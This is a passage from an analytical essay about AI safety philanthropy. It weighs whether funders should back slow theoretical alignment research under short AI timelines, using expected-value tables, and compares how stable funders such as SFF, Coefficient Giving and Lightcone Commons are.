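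Governance has a clearer record up to 2023. In the same dataset, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023. The headcount analysis found about 490 people in non-technical work in 2025, up from about 100 in 2022. It probably overcounts, since a researcher at one of the listed centres thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant questions. But even if half of the 490 were excluded, the governance headcount would have more than doubled in three years. Coefficient Giving's rising totals can't extend the funding series to 2026, because they cover technical safety, security and field-building but not governance.

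The evidence that experimental work grew is strong for 2025 and 2026 and mixed before that. New interpretability and evaluation groups account for much of the rise in headcount. The *Genealogy*'s search for AI safety papers, which counts each paper once, found 427 in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025, though part of that increase may come from authors using safety vocabulary more often. At Open Philanthropy, however, funding for experimental work other than evaluations probably also fell between 2022 and 2024, so experimenters did not all gain at theorists' expense.

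Manifund's *Trace* is the most ambitious attempt at a complete record. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* described a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Trace can sort the money by subject, but AI assigned most of the subject labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Trace also fills gaps with its own estimates. A user could find possible theory grants through the labels but would have to read about each one before trusting a total.

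The best-documented loss to theory came when MIRI stopped funding its agent foundations team. No list of grants would show this, however carefully labelled, because MIRI was paying for the team from old gifts and no funder's giving fell when it stopped. Someone who sorted grants by what the recipient is known for might make the opposite error and count Dustin Moskovitz's later gift to MIRI as money for agent foundations.

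## Whether slow research is worth funding when timelines are short

Much of the case against funding slow theory rests on the claim that research finished after transformative AI arrives is worth little, because companies will already have built the systems the researchers hoped to make safe. MIRI's leaders relied on this claim when they stopped funding agent foundations. Anyone who expects such AI within three years could use it to reject any project that would take longer.

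The rule ignores how uncertain the arrival date is and how much the research would be worth if it finished in time. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a funder can pay for a two-year experimental project worth 3 or a ten-year theoretical project worth 10, at the same total cost. Either is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives first. If $T$ is the time until it arrives, a project that takes $d$ years and is worth $V$ has an expected value of

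$$V \times P(T > d).$$

| Chance that AI arrives later than this | Two-year project | Ten-year project | Ten-year project, if AI help cuts it to five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 70%, 5 years 40%, 10 years 20% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 years 90%, 10 years 50% | 2.7 | 5.0 | At least 5.0 |

The funder should be almost indifferent in the first case and clearly prefer the ten-year theory project in the second. The theory project has the higher expected value whenever its chance of finishing in time is more than three-tenths of the two-year project's chance. This result depends heavily on the assumed values. If the theory were worth 6 instead of 10, its expected value in the first case would be 1.2, compared with 2.1 for the two-year project, and it would be only slightly ahead in the second.

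### What published forecasts imply

The two rows happen to be close to two published forecasts, both in Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026). One is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, whose median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. His forecast implies a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives before January 2029 and a 24 per cent chance that it arrives after January 2037. If both projects started in January 2027, the two-year project would be worth 2.2 and the ten-year project 2.4.

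The slow project comes out slightly ahead even under this forecast, because Kokotajlo leaves a 10 per cent chance that the date is more than 25 years away. Someone with the same median who ruled out any date after 2036 would see no value in the ten-year project. A funder therefore needs to know how much probability a forecast gives to late dates, which the median doesn't show.

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He lists foundational research among the kinds of work that can bring large benefits after a number of years. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably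 undervalue such projects.

Forecasts also change much faster than a ten-year project does. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. AI companies' leaders have given dates from mid-2027 to 2035 for fully automating AI research, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). A funder who recalculated after every revision might repeatedly start and stop slow projects without finishing any.

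### Which years matter most

The calculation gives a success the same weight whether AI arrives early or late. One reader of Ord's essay, who put a 50 per cent chance on full automation of AI research within five years, objected to this and argued that most people should plan for short timelines despite the uncertainty. The reader's reasoning was that an early arrival would be more dangerous and fewer people would have prepared for it, so each of them could make more difference. The reader also expected work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI came late, but thought work aimed at long timelines was less likely to be useful if AI came early.

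Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, reaches a different answer for funders. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover can achieve the most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. It recommends that researchers who can start immediately focus on the early part of that range and funders on the later part, because money is hard to spend well quickly but over a decade can pay for new organisations and eventually for AI workers. Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden change is more likely to concentrate power among very few people.

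These estimates make a stronger case for research that takes five to nine years than for the ten-year project. The project pays off only if AI arrives after 2036, and Forethought values a future with automation in 2045 well below one with automation in 2035, largely because authoritarian governments may have more influence by 2045. A funder who agreed would have to value the project's late successes at less than 10.

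### Unfinished theory as a guide for AI

The example also assumes that unfinished work is worthless, that every project succeeds, and that it doesn't matter how many people are already doing each kind of research. The next table changes one assumption at a time, again with invented numbers and the shorter timelines.

| Change | Two-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.0 |
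| Unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| There is a one-in-ten chance of a pause long enough for either project to finish | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| The funder postpones theory for two years, then needs two more to rebuild the group | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| So many similar experiments exist that another is worth half as much | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| The theory has an even chance of failing | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Nesov (2025) makes the best-known argument for the second row in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Future AI systems that do research will need direction, and people could give them a half-developed research programme to continue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, because interpretability and AI control methods may have practical uses soon anyway.

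In the ensuing discussion, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that some thought about a problem is better than none, but estimated that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing Nesov. The table shows that even a tenfold loss on unfinished work does not necessarily rule out funding it. Charbel-Raphaël's more important objection is that theorists could be working on experiments or policy instead. That objection disputes whether the theory deserves a 10.

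Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to tell the AI systems to pursue the unfinished programme. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, he argued, their automated researchers will probably never work on it, so theorists should put much of their effort into winning credibility. John Wentworth replied in April 2025 that theorists could direct publicly available models themselves. Resolution's founders now expect some of the best models to stay out of general use for significant periods, which makes Jurkovic's worry more serious.

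### How far AI can shorten the work

If AI help halves the length of the ten-year project, it doubles the project's value under short timelines, so the case for funding it depends heavily on whether AI can speed up the slow parts. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, separates carrying out a specified task from "formalization", turning a vague concern into a precise question. Africa expected AI to automate nearly all work on specified tasks within a year, but to improve formalization only by a factor of about two over 18 months, which is the factor the example assumes. That estimate is Africa's judgement, and Africa admits that there is hardly any quantitative evidence on formalization.

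Africa also thought that AI might automate well-defined theory 6 to 12 months after it automated experiments. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about two months later, so the delay was probably short for problems that had already been stated exactly. Slow theory benefits less from this automation because most of its problems have not been stated exactly.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiments or formal methods. He proposes doing a huge amount of this research and using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. A funder who expected this to work could reasonably leave most questions about the nature of agency to later AI systems.

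Some of those systems' mistakes may be very hard to catch, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) discusses. People who already understand the subject would be better placed to notice them, but training such people takes years. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ajeya Cotra, she wants people to spend the time before AI begins to automate AI research on things that inherently take a long time. Gaining the experience to judge theory fits that description better than proving theorems does.

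### Pauses, lost groups and crowded fields

A funder can also reason that urgent work should come first, because if AI arrives late, there will be time to start slow research later. The table omits one advantage of postponing, which is that the funder still has its money in the 30 per cent of cases where AI arrives during the two-year wait. That could make up for the project's lower value if the funder can still spend the money well.

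But waiting does a lot of harm if the group breaks up. The postponed project would finish 14 years from now, and the table assumes a 15 per cent chance that AI arrives after that. Paying a few theorists to continue, train students and write up old results would preserve most of the option to do the project later, for much less than the full project costs.

The possibility of a pause in AI development strengthens this argument, because slow theoretical work would benefit more from the extra years than experiments would. Funders who waited for a pause before supporting theory would lose part of that time to finding theorists.

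The case for funding theory also depends on how crowded each field is. If a field's total output grows with the logarithm of the number $n$ of people in it, one more person adds an amount proportional to $1/n$. The 2025 headcount included 12 theorists among about 620 technical staff, so on this assumption an extra theorist would add about 50 times as much to theory's output as an extra experimenter would add to experimental output. Even if the count missed four-fifths of the theorists, the ratio would be about nine. This favours theory unless theory as a whole is correspondingly less valuable than experiments. However, the calculation overstates crowding among experimenters, because they work on many different problems.

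AI systems may soon add to the crowding. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that worked on ten known failures and compares them with 28 people who had published on those failures. Its results cover only problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research. If AI can do measurable projects cheaply, paying people to do more of them achieves less. Africa advises grantmakers to stop paying for routine implementation and to support formalization and open-ended technical work.

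The theory could also be wrong. An even chance of that would halve the ten-year project's expected value, which in the longer-timelines case would fall from 5.0 to 2.5, slightly below that of the two-year project. Experiments fail too, but a funder usually finds out sooner and can spend the next grant on something else. To be worth funding, slow theory therefore needs either a much larger payoff or an intermediate result that would reveal a mistake.

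### What funders say they do

Coefficient Giving's AI Short Timelines Special Projects team, which Claire Zabel leads, works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its staff look for new initiatives and also start their own. The other AI teams each cover a subject and "hedge across different possible timelines".

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the funder's work is worth doing even under long timelines. This implies that urgent projects should still be useful if AI is late, but not that Coefficient Giving will fund projects that are useful only if AI is late, as slow theoretical work may be. In the same statement, the grantmaking head mentions a need to make progress on "neglected, time-intensive priorities", without saying which they are or how much money they will get. Slow projects also have to compete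 with urgent ones for staff time, which is still scarcer than money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund hedges differently, by letting its evaluators support applications outside its donors' stated priorities, which they sometimes do. This protects the fund against errors in those priorities, including errors about timelines, but only if some evaluator favours slow work.

### What should change a funder's mind

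A funder could test Nesov's argument now by giving one copy of an AI system an unfinished theoretical programme, such as the work on tiling agents, and giving a second copy only a plain description of the problem. Experts would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the copy with the unfinished programme got much further, unfinished theory would be worth more than the rule allows. If it did no better, or repeated the theorists' mistakes, Charbel-Raphaël's doubts would look justified.

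Funding for theory should also depend on whether safety methods keep working on new models. If methods that passed every test on one generation keep failing on the next, the two-year experiments are worth less than they seem and theory deserves more money. The case for theory weakens if the methods keep working as models become much more capable. Serious negotiations over a pause in AI development would strengthen the case for slow research. Forecasts that left almost no chance of advanced AI arriving more than ten years from now would be a strong reason not to start a ten-year project.

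Theorists can provide evidence that their work merits funding well before they finish it. A definition that lets someone outside the group predict how a real model will behave, or rule out a training method, would justify a longer grant. If several years pass without a definition that outsiders can use in these ways, a funder should be more doubtful, though less so if the group has shown why some plausible definitions fail. If AI systems start producing definitions that experts prefer to their own, a funder should move money from salaries to computing but keep paying enough theorists to judge what the systems produce.

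## Whether any present funder offers slow theory a stable home

Keeping a few theorists at work for ten years requires a funder that will still be paying them in the eighth. A stable home for slow theory would pass five tests:

1. The funder promises money for several years at a time.
2. The money comes from more than one independent source.
3. Continued support does not depend on results within a year or two.
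4. Individuals and small groups can get it.
5. The programme has already outlived a change of staff or strategy.

The last test, whether funding would survive a change in the funder's strategy, is easy to overlook. MIRI had about two years' spending in reserve and leaders who understood slow research, but it still stopped funding its agent foundations team when its strategy changed.

### Eight possible homes

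The table applies the tests to seven funders and to university posts, as of 1 November 2026.

| Possible home | Several years | Independent sources | Patient about results | Individuals and small groups | Outlived a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Sometimes, for organisations | Mostly one fortune | Sometimes | Limited | Yes |
| SFF | No, one round at a time | Two donors since 2026 | Mostly, within each grant | Yes | Partly |
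| Lightcone Commons | No, one round at a time | Yes, but they can leave | Depends on the evaluator | Yes | Too new |
| Transformative AI Fund | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Too new |
| Alignment Project | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Yes, when open | Not so far |
| Schmidt Sciences | One or two years in a 2026 call | Mostly one fortune | Unknown | Mainly academics | Unknown |
| Iliad | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
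| University posts | Yes, with tenure | Yes, across many universities | Yes, with tenure | Only people a department will hire | Yes |

No present funder passes all five tests. Tenure comes closest, because a tenured professor can spend eight years on a definition and keep their salary. But a department has to hire them first, and they usually need several years of publications to earn tenure, so it protects slow research only for people who have already succeeded at faster work.

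Professors also need grants to pay students and assistants. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government research funders, offers universities about $1.5 million per award, but only for one year and for subjects such as interpretability and control. US government funding may become less predictable. In 2026 the White House proposed that political appointees vet every public grant to universities and approve only those that "demonstrably advance the president's policy priorities", according to SEJ's *White House Plans to Vet Public Grants for 'American Values'*.

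Coefficient Giving has made some of the longest grants in the field, and its AI programme has kept growing through several changes of staff. But its long grants have gone to organisations, and individuals now have one fewer route to funding. In September 2026 it handed its career development and transition grants to BlueDot Impact, which pays up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. That requirement probably excludes someone who has already studied agent foundations for ten years.

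The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has held grant rounds every year since 2019, with changing panels of evaluators. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows the rounds growing from $2.01 million in late 2019 to $34.92 million in 2025, but not steadily. The two rounds of 2024 came to about $24 million, down from about $33 million in 2023, excluding Lightspeed Grants. Manifund puts SFF's total giving for 2024 at $41 million, so much of that year's money presumably went out by other routes, which included a new committee that makes grants without taking applications. Theorists who relied on the rounds therefore had less money to apply for in 2024, even though SFF gave more overall.

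SFF's evaluators are also short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, reports that the 2026 panel had over 200 applications and that each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on the work. That averages about nine minutes per application. In practice, evaluators skim most applications and study a few, and Mowshowitz regularly worked extra hours and still felt "starved for time". A theorist applying under these conditions needs an evaluator who already knows the work, and that evaluator may not be on the next panel.

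A typical grant from the Transformative AI Fund would pay for at most about a year of work at Abram Demski's rate. EA Funds expects most of these grants to return little or nothing, which leaves room for speculative theory, but it had not published any of the grants by 1 November.

Iliad is the hardest funder to assess. It has taken down its request for theory-driven research on ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Its general call remains open, but a theorist would have to ask whether Iliad could support several years of work.

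### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is a platform through which several donors can fund the same projects without pooling their money. Oliver Habryka launched it in July 2026. It uses a version of SFF's method in which evaluators and donors rank projects by priority. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose that one donor has $10 million to give, another has $5 million, and both want a theory group to receive $150,000. The first pays $100,000 and the second $50,000. If the first donor leaves, the second pays the full $150,000 if the group is near the top of its priority list. But the second donor also has to cover more of every other project the two had shared, so its $5 million runs out sooner and a group near the bottom of the list gets nothing.

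Lightcone Commons lets donors leave at any time before a round closes. Once they lock in their choices, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently excludes anyone who doesn't. Grantees are therefore well protected after an award but have no assurance that the donors will return for the next round.

Several of Habryka's changes should help theorists. Evaluators can stick to subjects they understand, so a specialist could join just to assess theory. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Invited grantors can also pay a project immediately from their own budgets and recover the money if the next round funds it, which could support a researcher between grants.

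Lightcone Commons first planned a funding round every three months and now aims for one a month. At that pace, a theorist who had just lost a grant could apply again within weeks, but the grants themselves would not last any longer.

The way evaluators are paid works against small fields. They receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so an evaluator would earn $14,400 for directing $720,000 to five theorists, but $100,000 for directing $5 million to large experimental groups. The fifteen evaluators confirmed by 1 November included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both know agent foundations as well as anyone, but they also decided to stop funding it at MIRI.

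By November the organisers expected to grant about $45 million in the first round, roughly twice Habryka's original estimate. They had not yet published the grants, so outsiders could not tell how much of the money was for theory.

### Programmes that ended, paused or changed

The Alignment Project drew support from at least 16 governments, companies and philanthropic bodies, more than any other funder in the table. Its grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and it invited applications from independent teams as well as universities, start-ups and non-profits, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. Even so, a second competition in 2026 is not guaranteed, and the academic grants that UK AISI expects to offer instead may be less open to people without a university post.

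Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025 and later funded 21 more on a related subject. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation. By November 2026 Schmidt Sciences had not named his successor or announced the results of two funding calls whose decisions were due that summer. It is still offering up to three residencies for 2027 at $160,000 each, with alignment among the priority subjects. It should become clear in the next few months whether the programme can survive the change of leader.

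The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme, and is not taking applications in autumn 2026. Doctoral funding is one of the few ordinary ways for a young theorist to spend several years on one problem, so the pause matters more than one might expect from the small number of fellows.

Other funders have stopped or become less active, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI industry's AI Safety Fund. The Navigation Fund, set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that this money seems never to have materialised, and the Navigation Fund has removed AI safety from its website.

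Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, even though the fund had many independent donors. Longview reported $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, or about $690 each. Such a fund can lose any one donor with little effect, but it still depends on an organisation willing to run it.

SFF can also change its recommendations after announcing them. According to Manifund, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth on 3 October 2026, citing public statements he had made.

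Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants, can decline to process a grant even if the evaluators support it. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC expects to refuse more often if events around AI become more chaotic, though this should affect advocacy groups more than theorists.

### One fortune behind several funders

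Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons all now distribute money from Dustin Moskovitz, so a theorist who applies to all three may not have three fully separate chances. Besides giving through Coefficient Giving, he is paying for 46 per cent of SFF's main 2026 round and tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Jaan Tallinn is the other large donor to SFF and Lightcone Commons, but his support is not fully independent of Moskovitz's. At the launch of Lightcone Commons, Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave the same amount. Without Moskovitz, the other tentative pledges came to about $9.3 million. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the round could have lost Tallinn's money too, unless someone else had given the missing $700,000 or so.

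Shared money makes a large difference to the risk. Imagine a theory group with three funders, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of stopping in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stop in the same year is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. If all three depend entirely on a donor who has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the field, the chance is at least one in ten. The real risk lies somewhere between these figures, because Tallinn and others also contribute.

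Depending on one fortune is less harmful when different people decide how to spend it. Coefficient Giving's staff might turn down a proposal that an SFF evaluator then supports with Moskovitz's money. This protects theorists from one grantmaker's taste or lack of expertise, but not from a fall in Moskovitz's wealth like the one in 2022, or from a decision to spend it elsewhere.

Good Ventures has dropped causes before, in 2024, although it later returned to some of them. One reader replied to *An update from Good Ventures* that almost all of the world's 8.1 billion people gave less than Moskovitz to that reader's favourite causes. This is a fair defence of Moskovitz, but it also shows how much those causes depend on one donor.

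In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made about $9.7 million of its recommendations conditional on matching gifts, to bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on its own process. None of the six grants to theorists described earlier included a matching pledge, so the theorists didn't have to raise matching funds but also got no new help in finding a second donor.

### Whether new donors would help

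A lot of new money may soon become available. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to give. One ten-thousandth of the lower figure would pay about 25 slow-theory researchers at Demski's rate, twice the number of theorists in the 2025 headcount.

Mowshowitz doubts that new donors will look for such people. He expects many of them to be busy and unfamiliar with philanthropy, and to default to "legible, safe choices" or to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. He hopes Lightcone Commons will help by letting new donors rely on the judgement of people who know the field.

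Donors who work at AI companies would also provide less stability than the same number of donors with unrelated sources of wealth. Many hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce their giving all at once. Those who sold their shares and soon moved the money into other investments would add more stability than those who gave shares year by year.

Some new donors may add their money to existing institutions. Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who will give more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to oversee its growing work advising major philanthropists. A donor who followed that advice would make Coefficient Giving less dependent on Moskovitz, but would do little to help a theorist its staff had already rejected.

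The GTR AI Safety Fund looks more promising as an independent source because it is open to individuals and willing to support an organisation over several years. But it has no published record of supporting theory, and the four grantees Manifund names work mainly on other things. One substantial grant to a theory group would be better evidence than the fund's broad terms.

### What a more stable arrangement would cost

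An endowment gives the longest promise. If a fund earns a return $r$ after inflation and pays a researcher an amount $A$ each year without shrinking, it needs a starting sum of

$$E = \frac{A}{r}.$$

Endowing one permanent post at Demski's $144,000 a year would cost $3.6 million, assuming a 4 per cent return. The same money, spent directly and earning no return, would pay five researchers for five years at that salary. A donor who expects transformative AI within a decade should be reluctant to endow the post, because most of the money would still be unspent when that AI arrived.

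An endowment also needs firm legal terms. MIRI could spend old gifts on policy because it was free to change its plans, and another institute with a general endowment could do the same. Restricting the money to slow theory would prevent that, but it would also tie up millions of dollars if the theory turned out to be a dead end.

Donors could instead pay for tenured posts. The university would then provide colleagues, students and a procedure for replacing people who leave. The donor would give up much of the control, since a department will want to choose its own professor and may prefer someone whose papers its mathematicians or computer scientists already admire. Creating a post can also take years. Funding tenured professors to work on alignment, as the Alignment Project has done, is quicker, but they can return to other problems when their grants end.

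A fixed share of a large fund would protect theory from competing with urgent projects in every round. The right share depends on the fund's size. One per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would be $10 million, enough for 69 researchers at Demski's rate. There may not yet be 69 people worth funding, in which case the staff would have to accept weaker proposals, count ordinary theory as slow theory or save the money for later. One per cent of the first Lightcone Commons round would pay for only three researchers for a year.

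A fixed percentage also provides less money when the fund shrinks. A minimum sum would solve this, but other grantees would then bear more of any cut. Habryka does not plan separate tracks for particular subjects at Lightcone Commons, though any donor there can informally reserve money for theory by giving part of a budget to an evaluator who specialises in it.

Long general-support grants need the fewest new arrangements, because Coefficient Giving already makes them to organisations. Their main drawback is that a funder will sometimes keep paying for work it no longer believes in. A rolling grant limits this. The funder promises five years of money and adds another year annually if it is still satisfied. When it decides to stop, the researcher has four years of funding left, which comes to $576,000 at Demski's rate. A two-year notice period would halve that amount and still give a theorist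 time to finish a line of work or find another job.

The funder could judge how well the researcher had explained the failed definitions and what remained to be tried, instead of counting papers. This would take an expert's time every year and would be easy to do badly, since a researcher who is stuck can still write a persuasive account of the work.

Two donors with separate fortunes could share such a grant, each promising to cover the other's half for a year if the other left. For a group of five at Demski's rate, each donor would pay $360,000 a year and need to keep another $360,000 in reserve. Either donor could then change strategy without closing the group at once.
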